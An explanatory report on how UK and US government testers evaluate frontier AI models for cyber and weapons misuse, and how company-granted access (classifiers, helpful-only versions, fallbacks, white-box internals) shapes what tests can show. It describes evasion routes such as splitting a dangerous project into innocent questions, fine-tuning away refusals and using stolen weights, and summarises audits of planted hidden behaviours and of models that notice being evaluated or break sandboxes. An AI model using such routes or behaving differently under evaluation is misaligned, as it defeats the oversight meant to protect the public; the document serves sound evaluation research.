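# Why government evaluations of AI models depend on the access companies grant

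## What government testers measure, and what stands between them and the model

Governments test the most advanced AI models to find out how much they could help a person cause serious harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States both run these tests, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Private companies build the models, and they usually decide which version the testers may use, which protections stay on, how long the test lasts and how much to explain to the testers. These decisions strongly affect what an evaluation can establish.

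In November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, for organisations that apply for it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's filters block requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), and Anthropic then serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. A tester who asks Fable for a working exploit against widely used software therefore gets a reply from Opus 4.8. The reply is evidence that the filters caught the request as worded, but it gives no evidence about whether the underlying model could have written the exploit, and any score for the reply's quality would apply to Opus 4.8.

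If the tester can send the same request to a version with no filters and no training to refuse, a single piece of working code is enough to show that the model has the ability. If the code fails, the test shows only that the model did not manage the task with these instructions and tools, and a more patient attacker might get further. (Testers call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation".) Either way, the tester still does not know how long a member of the public would need to get the same code out of Fable. Only a working exploit from the public product would settle both that question and whether the model has the ability.

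Mythos is closer to the unprotected version than Fable is, but it still has some safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June announcement of the first pair, describes Mythos as the same model as Fable, with safeguards lifted "in some areas".

### The layers of a deployed system

A commercial model reaches its customers as a stack of parts, which the company adds roughly in this order.

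The base model is the bottom layer. The company trains a network to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and the network picks up a great deal of knowledge in the process. But it is trained to continue text rather than answer questions. Given a chemistry question, it may well produce four more, as if it were completing an exam paper.

Instruction training teaches the model to respond to requests. The company shows it requests paired with good replies, then rewards it for better ones. Later training of this kind can also add ability, particularly in coding and long chains of reasoning, so the finished model may differ from the base model in ability as well as behavior.

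Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. It adjusts the same numerical parameters (the weights) as the earlier stages, and companies commonly mix it in with instruction training, so they can't simply switch off refusals in a finished model. To give testers a model that does not refuse, a company has to train a separate version or keep one from an earlier stage.

Classifiers are separate from the main model. An input classifier checks the request before the main model receives it, and an output classifier checks the answer before the customer sees it. The company can therefore turn classifiers off for a single account, or make them stricter or looser, without changing the main model. Anthropic tuned the June classifiers conservatively, accepting that they would block some harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Help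 Net Security reports that blocks fell by about 55% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and the company considers the newer safeguards just as robust. The number of blocked requests a tester counts on a public product therefore depends partly on how strict the company has made the classifiers.

The last layer is account monitoring, in which the company looks for patterns across many conversations and can suspend the customer behind them. Someone who splits a dangerous project into twenty innocent-looking questions may get each one past the classifiers, but the company may still notice the pattern when it reviews the whole account. A test that sends prompts one at a time doesn't measure this layer.

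A customer uses the model and its safeguards together and sees a single reply, usually with no way to tell which part produced a refusal. Even the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation, can be the cause. For a tester, the company can switch off the classifiers, exempt the account from monitoring, and replace the released model with a version without refusal training. UK AISI asked for much the same access in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*: a "Helpful Only" version alongside the version due for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and the means to fine-tune the model, or train it further on data of the tester's choosing. It also gave non-logging guarantees as an example of how evaluators could protect the integrity of their tests.

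A helpful-only model has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse them, while a base model has had neither kind of training. People often confuse the two, presumably because both lack refusal training. When a base model does poorly on a virology question, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but fail to produce it because it hasn't been trained to answer questions. A tester can help by putting worked examples before the question, but a low score is still hard to interpret. A helpful-only model tries to answer whatever the tester asks, so its failures are more likely to reflect a lack of ability. It is also closer to what an attacker would have after breaking a finished product's safeguards, since attackers want a model that follows instructions.

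### Three questions inside misuse risk

Misuse risk, the chance that a person uses a model to cause serious harm, depends on what the model can do, how hard its safeguards are to get past, and who can obtain it. Each of these factors requires different tests.

UK AISI describes several methods for measuring capability. The least demanding is a set of questions, with another model marking the answers against experts' rubrics. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, domain experts probe the model by hand. The most laborious method is the uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains uplift as the assistance a user gets beyond what that person already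 knows. Uplift is arguably what governments care about most, since a model that recites a textbook adds little to the danger. It is also hard to measure, because testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. They use harmless tasks instead, and then have to show that those tasks resemble the real thing. Methods are still unsettled, and the US centre has a draft on evaluating uplift open for public comment until February 2027, according to NIST, its parent standards agency.

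Testers evaluate safeguards by trying to get forbidden help out of the protected system and recording what worked and how much effort it took. AISI lists this area separately from misuse, although one test can cover both. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that FedScoop reported on, is an example. The data company Scale AI built its 600 questions in partnership with the US centre, choosing questions with ambiguous uses over openly harmful ones, and ran about 30 models on them. The models were right about half the time, and the best model about 67% of the time. Those figures measure capability. Scale also tested safeguards, and found that models which recognised a question as having possible harmful uses still answered it in most scenarios. The two measurements interfere with each other, because testers can't mark a question that a model refuses to answer.

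Availability has the least to do with the model itself. Anyone can use Fable, while an organisation has to apply for Mythos. Open-weight models are the most available, because anyone can download their parameters. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27 when AISI and CAISI examined the model's hacking ability. A person who runs published weights on their own machines has no company classifier or account monitoring to get past, and can train the refusals away. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in the same position.

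No single kind of access is enough to assess capability, safeguards and availability. A helpful-only model is best for measuring capability, but it has no refusals to attack, so safeguards are best tested on the released product. That product reveals capability only where its safeguards let an answer through. A copy of the full weights would allow the deepest tests of capability, but it would not include the classifiers and monitoring that run on the company's servers, so a tester with only the weights would miss much of what an attacker faces. Testers have to learn about availability from the company, because access to a model doesn't show whom the company approves for the restricted version, how well it guards the weights or whether it plans to publish them.

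Judging risk also requires combining the answers. A very capable model that has strong safeguards and is open only to a few vetted organisations may well be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download.

### The bodies that do the testing

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute was needed partly because outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models, and partly because only governments can run tests that draw on very sensitive national security knowledge. The paper also says that AISI is not a regulator, does not declare any system "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions.

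CAISI is part of NIST, within the US Department of Commerce. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre took the name in that page's title in 2026, and its evaluations up to that summer carry the older name, CAISI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to an Associated Press story that La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

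The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its authority comes from law, whereas AISI and CAISI work through voluntary agreements. Companies that sign the Code of Practice accompanying the Act commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access.

### A ladder of access

The Code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice. To fill this gap, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common vocabulary with three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

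The paper uses standard terms for access to the model. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access opens some of the internals. The tester may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each possible next piece of text, or may fine-tune the model. White-box access lets the tester see and alter all the internals, including the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text) and the gradients (how the result would shift if each parameter changed slightly). The paper then combines the three dimensions into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

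| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Matching term in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with a helpful-only version, checkpoints from training, reasoning traces and classifiers that can be turned off | Minimal: system prompt, topics in and out of the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 working days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the classifiers' responses | Substantial: tool settings, detailed account of the company's own test methods | At least 20 working days | "State of the art" |
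| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, full access to the classifiers | Comprehensive: contents of the datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 working days | "More innovative" |

The match with the Code is the authors' own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others are possible. They also worked from public information, so companies may be giving more access in private than the ladder reflects.

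"Black-box" access, as Charnock and colleagues use the term, covers more than an ordinary customer gets. They include the helpful-only model and the classifier switches, reasonably, because the tester still sees only inputs and outputs. The category therefore contains both the public product and a version without safeguards, which is the biggest single difference in access for misuse testing. A statement that testers had "black-box access" could mean either. The information provided at AL1 is labelled "minimal", but it includes the design of the filters and their measured performance, which count as substantial on Charnock and colleagues' own scale of disclosure.

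Testers don't ordinarily get even AL1, the lowest level of access, which includes 20 working days. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had about a week. The paper reports no known case, as of January 2026, of an external evaluator trying white-box access on a closed model, so the case for AL3 rests on research with open models.

The ladder is mainly about capability and safeguards. It covers availability only marginally, for example in AL3's rules on which employees can reach the model. The authors intend companies to be able to choose a different depth of access on each dimension for each model and each release, rather than treat the levels as a single scale. They do not think that generous access on one dimension makes up for limited access on another. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A tester limited to prompts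 will find it very hard to detect one, even with the entire training dataset.

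## What testing through the public interface can and cannot show

The least access a tester can have is an ordinary customer's account. This is less than the lowest level Charnock and colleagues describe, because the company supplies no special version of the model, leaves every safeguard on and shares no information beyond its public documentation. The tester sends requests through the application programming interface (API), the same connection businesses use to build products on the model.

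### From prompt to score

Suppose a government tester wants to know whether a model can break into a practice computer and find the flag hidden there. A test program sends the API the task and a description of the tools the model may use. If the request passes the company's input classifier, the model issues commands, reads the results and tries again until it gives an answer or runs out of budget. An output classifier can cut off the answer partway. A script or a second model then marks the attempt.

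Testers can easily mistake a blocked request for a wrong answer. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable, the API returns a successful response labelled "refusal" rather than an error that would halt the test, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for its open-source testing software Inspect, warns that a refused attempt typically scores zero, "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Inspect can raise an error instead, but only if the tester turns that setting on. The model's own refusals carry the same label, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, though a second field names the classifier responsible for a block. A careful tester can therefore count blocks separately from wrong answers.

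Testing through the public interface is the right way to find out what a member of the public can get from the product. The tester faces the whole deployed system, including the system prompt and monitoring, so if they find a working exploit, nobody can object that the company supplied an unrepresentative version. The company doesn't choose the date of the test or approve the findings, and other people can open an account, send the same prompts and check the result. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, noted that some evaluations need no collaboration from developers, although comprehensive ones sometimes require components such as data and code.

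### Why the score is only a lower bound

Public access works much less well for measuring capability. Let r be the probability that the system refuses a task, and c the probability that the model succeeds when it does answer. The tester then observes a success rate of

(1 − r) × c

Suppose a model solves 60% of the hacking tasks it answers (c = 0.6), and its safeguards block 95% of the tasks it is given (r = 0.95). Out of 1,000 tasks, the safeguards block 950. The model answers the other 50 and solves 30, so the tester records a success rate of 3%. A weak model that never refuses and solves 3% of the tasks would get the same score, but the first model would be far more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards.

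Refusals can only reduce the score, so 3% is a valid but not very informative lower bound on what the model can do.

Dropping the refusals and dividing 30 by 50 gives the correct 60% only if the safeguards block tasks at random, and companies design them to block the dangerous ones. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 tasks are mild and 500 are serious, and that without safeguards the model would solve 90% of the mild tasks and 30% of the serious ones, or 60% overall. The safeguards stop all the serious tasks and 450 of the mild ones. The refusal rate is still 95%, but the 50 tasks that get through are all mild, and the model solves 45 of them. Dropping the refusals now gives 90%. That is higher than the true 60%, so it is no longer even a lower bound, and it contains no information about the serious tasks.

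Scoring choices have changed published results by large amounts. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports two scores that the testing firm Vals AI gave Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a second model answered the blocked questions, the score was 93.18%, the second best Vals AI had recorded. When refusals counted as failures, it was 55.56%, in 94th place. If Fable's own answers were about as accurate as the combined set, a refusal rate of around 40% would account for the whole difference.

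### When a weaker model answers

Another model contributed to the 93.18% result. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, while API customers have to set up this "fallback" themselves. The fallback is meant to give less help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes Opus 5 as less capable in biology than Fable 5.

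With fallback, if the weaker model solves a share w of the tasks passed to it, the observed success rate becomes (1 − r)c + rw. For the earlier figures and w = 0.3, the score rises from 3% to 31.5%, and the weaker model contributes 28.5 percentage points of that total.

Testers can usually tell, with some effort, when a fallback model has answered. The API response names the model, and Inspect records it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, testers of Fable 5 had to search a separate log. Fallback causes more trouble in long tasks. Anthropic documents that once a conversation has fallen back, later requests that allow fallback can go directly to the weaker model for about an hour. A single flagged command early in a simulated attack could therefore send most of the remaining work to Opus 4.8. When the API streams an answer as it is being written, Fable can also write the beginning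 and the fallback model the end.

Outside testers of Fable 5 have reported fallbacks, where another model takes over a task, in different ways. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index and published a single score that included them. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% for tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Some of that gap may reflect harder tasks rather than a weaker model. Anthropic doesn't use Fable to report hacking ability. The cybersecurity scores on its Fable 5.2 page, including 76.3% on a benchmark of simulated attack scenarios, are from Mythos 5.2. A company can run its own tests on a less restricted version that outsiders with customer accounts can't choose.

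### Rate limits, bans and moving targets

Companies limit how many requests an account may send in a given time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that these limits may keep testers from getting statistically significant results. Anthropic counts refused requests towards its limits. It also charges for some refusals, including those in biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

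A thorough test of a model looks much like an attempt to misuse it. A tester who sends thousands of requests for exploits produces the pattern that account monitoring is designed to detect, and if the company suspends the account, the test ends early. The tester might avoid a ban by spreading the work over several accounts, but would then be evading a safeguard that a real attacker would have to face.

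Testing through the public interface can also expose confidential questions to the company. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, so the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a private set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests. A government with secret questions about weapons has much stronger reasons to refuse such terms.

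The system can also change while its name stays the same. In June 2026 a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and triggered a downgrade to the weaker model, but the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. When refusal rates are high, small adjustments can greatly change the observed success rate. If r falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the observed success rate in the earlier example doubles from 3% to 6%, although the model's ability hasn't changed.

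Anthropic had also planned to degrade Fable 5's answers to people who seemed to be building competing models, and said the change "will not be visible to the user". After researchers protested, it made the downgrade visible within about a day. Under the original plan, a tester who seemed to be building a competing model would have received worse answers instead of refusals that could be counted.

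Charnock and colleagues say that a model's reasoning trace can help testers tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on ability. But Fable 5 never returns its raw trace, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Customers receive none of the reasoning by default, though they can request a summary. If they instead ask the model to write its reasoning into the answer, a classifier may block the request.

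### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts to get a working exploit and every one fails. The true success rate could still be nearly 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, the conventional threshold for ruling something out. (As a rule of thumb, n failures and no successes leave an upper bound of about 3/n.)

If the true success rate is 0.5%, a tester who makes 300 attempts has about a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of seeing no success. In 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 99%. An attacker with a script may well be able to make that many attempts, and may need only one to work.

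Refusals further weaken a run of failures as evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a model succeeds on 10% of the tasks it answers, but safeguards block 95% of tasks, its observed success rate is 0.5%, and 300 public attempts have a 22% chance of producing no successes. With the same safeguards, an upper bound of 1% on the observed rate is compatible with a success rate of up to 20% on answered tasks. Lowering the bound on the observed rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and at that volume rate limits start to interfere with testing.

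All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and similar to those an attacker would make. Sending one badly worded prompt 300 times yields much less information than the formula suggests.

### AISI's 2024 tests of public models

Public access was more informative when safeguards were weaker. In April 2024 UK AISI tested five publicly available models, and in May it published the results without naming the models. Before the April tests, it had already tested one unreleased model, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

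UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* reports that the institute wrote more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions and compared the models with experts who had web search and up to an hour per question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. The models also got three attempts at each of 105 capture-the-flag hacking challenges. The best solved more than half of the 83 aimed at high school students but made little progress on the 12 for university students. Two of the three models that tried short software tasks completed 20–40% of them, and no model finished a task that would take a human expert many hours.

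AISI then tested the safeguards on four of the models, using only standard API queries. Most models usually refused when asked openly for harmful help, although one complied with up to 28% of the private questions. When AISI used fairly basic attacks, every model complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question. To check whether the attacks also made the answers worse, AISI applied them to harmless questions on similar subjects and saw no substantial drop in accuracy. It described the results as only a snapshot of what the models could do.

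The capability scores are now out of date. UK AISI later reported that the success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from 9% in late 2023 to 50%, and that in 2025 it tested the first model able to complete tasks meant for experts with over ten years' experience. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of UK AISI's multi-step attack simulations.

As companies improve their safeguards, the public product becomes safer to release but much less useful for finding out what the underlying model can do. AISI's science questions resembled those a user might ask for ordinary work, and the 2024 models seem to have answered them freely, so r was probably close to zero and the scores were close to c. Two years later, Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

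### The dispute over black-box access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that such testing has limits that don't depend on any one company's filters. Testers can't try every possible input, so they choose prompts by rules of thumb and tend to miss failures that very different prompts would trigger. They can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but they can't rule one out with a finite number of queries unless they add assumptions, such as the one above that the tester's 300 attempts resemble an attacker's.

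Casper and colleagues also object that outsiders can't study a system's filters separately from the model. A developer that knows the test questions could change the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Testers with access to the internals can calculate which changes to an input make the model more likely to fail, instead of searching by trial and error. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models at the time came from running that calculation on an open model and trying the result on the closed one.

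Casper and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that internal access can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users' politics. If the auditor could find no trace in the model's internal activations of whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of sample conversations. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this kind of analysis thoroughly at scale.

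Cen and Alur (2024) give the best reply in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, where they treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. A company could hand over its training data, code and network design, and the auditor still wouldn't know how the finished model behaves, because training with the same data, code and design can produce models that behave differently. Querying the trained model gives direct evidence of its behavior. It also exposes fewer trade secrets, and the same test works on different companies' models and after a model is redesigned. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more access, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest.

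An audit's starting presumption affects how much a company has reason to disclose. If the audit presumes that a model complies with a rule until someone proves otherwise, a failure to find violations leaves that presumption standing, so the company has a reason to disclose as little as possible. If the audit presumes a violation, the company has to supply evidence of compliance and gains by granting more access. A government that treats 300 failed attempts at misuse as proof that a model is harmless therefore rewards the company for restricting access.

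The reply is weakest where Cen and Alur claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Later experiments partly support each side. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and had an AI investigator look for them. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. Its best result, 58%, came from a black-box tool in which another model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue, and no tool that used the models' internals did as well. But chat products don't ordinarily let customers have the model continue raw text outside the chat format, so the result supports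 black-box methods more than testing through the public interface. The gains also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. After the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the best tool still succeeded in 82.6% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but the gains largely disappeared on models that had learned it from example conversations. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box audits missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom the model served. The static tests used only 30 completions for each technique and model, so even with no detections, the true detection rate could be almost 10%.

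In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied how much of a model's internals an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make and how much computing power the analysis used. Extra queries and computing power mattered more than internal access for estimating whether small models treated two groups equally. Internal access was decisive for detecting a developer that passed off the answer to one input as the answer to another. For detecting lies by large language models, access to one internal layer made most of the difference, and further layers added little. They conclude that companies and auditors can sometimes trade one resource for another.

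None of the three tasks involved hacking or weapons, where refusals limit how much a tester can learn from extra queries. If safeguards block 95% of requests at random, a tester can compensate by sending twenty times as many, as far as rate limits allow, but sending more won't help if the safeguards block every serious request.

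## What a model without safeguards reveals about capability

When safeguards block every serious request, a tester can learn more about the model only if the company removes them. In the earlier formula, the observed score is (1 − r) × c, where r is the refusal rate and c is the success rate when the model answers. The tester wants r as near zero as possible so that the score approaches c. A company can lower r by switching off its classifiers, supplying a helpful-only model or handing over the base model, but each option leaves a different obstacle in place.

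### What is still in the way

Switching off the classifiers is the easiest option, but the model can still refuse requests. In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biology filters off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's published account of its testing, reports that the later version scored higher than all the human experts on SecureBio's written questions. In open-ended conversation, though, the models recognised high-risk requests and gave only short, high-level answers. They also refused one set of agent tasks at a high rate, which limited what SecureBio could conclude. SecureBio reported a score corrected for refusals, which was level with those of other leading models. If the correction simply leaves out refused tasks, it has the weakness described earlier, because the tasks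 a model refuses are probably the dangerous ones.

A helpful-only model avoids most of this problem. The company makes one through post-training, the stage after base-model training, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The tester therefore gets a separate version of the released model, which may still refuse some tasks or differ a little in ability. If this version refuses a fraction r′ of tasks and solves a fraction c′ of those it answers, the tester observes a success rate of (1 − r′) × c′. Suppose the released model's true rate is 60%, while the helpful-only version refuses 10% of tasks and solves 57% of the rest. The tester records about 51%, which is below the true rate but much closer to it than the 3% from the public product in the earlier example.

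Outsiders have trouble judging r′ because companies use loose labels. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that Anthropic had called some test versions of Claude "low-refusal" without saying how often they refused, and that models Meta had tested "without guardrails" still refused requests. OpenAI described a version of GPT-5.5 that it gave to governments as having "reduced refusals", which is no more exact. Reassuringly, some evidence suggests that reducing refusals need not reduce ability. When Bowen and colleagues trained Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models to be helpful-only, refusals fell a lot and accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions held up. But those questions mostly test recall, and performance on a long hacking task might suffer more.

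The helpful-only version that is tested can also be older than the final model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. According to its system card, expert red teaming and trials with human participants take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran the red teaming and trials on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It used the automated tests to check that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model. For the automated biology tests, Anthropic tried several snapshots, with and without refusal training, and reported the highest score. This is a sensible way to estimate the upper limit of a model's capability, though the highest of several noisy scores will tend to be slightly too high.

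Base models have no trained refusals, but they are the worst of the three to test because nobody has trained them to follow instructions or to carry out hacking tasks with many steps. A little further training could bring out knowledge that the base model fails to use, and a thief who had the weights could do that training. A low score on an untouched base model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. The tester would have to train the model before testing it, which requires deeper access than sending prompts.

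### Which versions governments have received

Anthropic and OpenAI both described their work with governments in September 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI and UK AISI received models "from completely unprotected versions to models with full safeguards", along with helpful-only variants for measuring capability and scoring how harmful outputs were. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that UK AISI received helpful-only variants "with certain guardrails removed" while testing safeguards against biological misuse, and that OpenAI switched off selected protections during the tests. UK AISI confirmed that both companies had given it in-depth access.

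For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI two checkpoints each, one representative of the planned launch version and one with reduced refusals. AISI can also have the filters turned off. Its *Incident Report*, on a July 2026 test that went wrong, says that disabling developers' cyber classifiers was standard in AISI's cyber testing, to measure the models' maximum capability.

None of these accounts clearly shows a government testing a true base model. The closest is Anthropic's remark that testers could first develop attacks "against base models" and then move on to better defended ones. Anthropic more likely meant the ordinary model without its classifiers than the literal meaning, a model straight from its first training. The surrounding text is about adding layers of protection one at a time, and a model that has never learned to refuse doesn't need to be jailbroken. OpenAI's list contains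 no base model. Some developers publish base versions of their open-weight models, which governments can download like anyone else. The lack of clear evidence of base-model testing matters little for measuring capability, since a helpful-only model is better for that purpose.

### The worst-case argument

Normally only the company and its chosen testers can use a helpful-only model, but Bowen and colleagues give the standard argument for why it matters to public safety. Attackers keep finding jailbreaks for protected models. Customers who are allowed to fine-tune a model may be able to train away its refusals, and researchers have repeatedly got past the moderation meant to prevent this. Thieves or insiders may take the weights and run the model without any external filters. In each case the attacker ends up with something close to the helpful-only model, so that model's abilities approximate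 the worst case.

A helpful-only score approximates some of these routes better than others. Someone who jailbreaks the public product still faces account monitoring, has to spend time on the attack and may get worse answers as a result, so the score probably overstates what that person obtains. Someone with stolen weights can go further than the tester did and train the model to be better at hacking or biology, so the score is not a strict upper limit. OpenAI tried this kind of training on its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, to find out how dangerous an adversary could make them. A government learns from a helpful-only score what to expect if the safeguards fail, but not how likely they are to fail.

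For that reason, Bowen and colleagues want companies to test each model before and after applying safeguards, and to let government agencies do the same. They explain what each pair of results would imply.

| | Protected model refuses reliably | Protected model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model shows no dangerous ability | Probably safe to offer through an API or as open weights | Perhaps safe now, but the company needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
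| Unguarded model shows dangerous ability | Perhaps safe through a restricted API; the company must guard the weights | Not safe to deploy until the company strengthens the safeguards |

They illustrated the scheme with four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the protected models to answer. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 45%. A test of knowledge alone would have put o1 and GPT-4o in the same category, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, while the other three models complied with 10–15%.

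The numbers deserve little weight. On 39 questions, 10–15% is about four to six answers, and recalling chemistry is very different from helping someone make a weapon. The same researchers acknowledge in a plain-language summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), that the illustrative limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance are arbitrary.

Bowen and colleagues argue for testing both a model's safeguards and its abilities without them, because evaluations also serve planning. Refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the company's methods are ready for a dangerous successor, and the unguarded model's score indicates how much protection the weights need. They are replying to the objection that evaluators need to show only that the model can't do serious harm without safeguards or that its safeguards are reliable, since either finding makes the other test much less important. Their reply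 is strongest where companies release new models every few months, because the harmless model and the dangerous one may then be less than a year apart.

Few companies met the standard in March 2025. OpenAI had published results for both protected and low-refusal versions of o1. Anthropic reported only on its low-refusal versions, and Google only on the protected Gemini 1.5. Meta said in a single sentence that it had detected no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1, but did not say which version it had tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no detailed evaluation of either kind. Government and other independent testers mostly worked with protected models, and the researchers thought this might be because the testers could not get unprotected ones.

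By 2026, access had improved more than reporting. Both governments had two versions of GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's card doesn't specify which one produced AISI's cyber scores. When CAISI's experts tested the model's hacking skills by hand, they used the launch version and switched to the other whenever it refused. This is an efficient way to find out what the model can do, but it produces one mixed result rather than the comparison Bowen and colleagues asked for. Anthropic's practice of publishing the highest score across variants has the same effect.

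### AISI's cyber tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI's most closely watched results of 2026 come from two kinds of test. One is a suite of 95 narrow capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. The security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the harder tasks, which include reverse engineering, attacks on cryptography and exploits for memory flaws. AISI averages the results of five attempts at each task.

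According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded on the expert tasks 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The gap between the top two means very little. The error margins in OpenAI's card imply that the expert set has about 21 tasks, and with five attempts at each, 2.8 percentage points would be three attempts out of 105. Earlier publications put Mythos Preview ahead, with 73% to GPT-5.5's 66.7%.

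The narrow tasks test skills one at a time. To see whether a model can link them, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model begins without passwords or accounts. It has to explore the network, find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

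AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole sequence, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts. Both counts later rose, partly because of a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but even one complete run shows that a model can carry out the whole sequence under these conditions.

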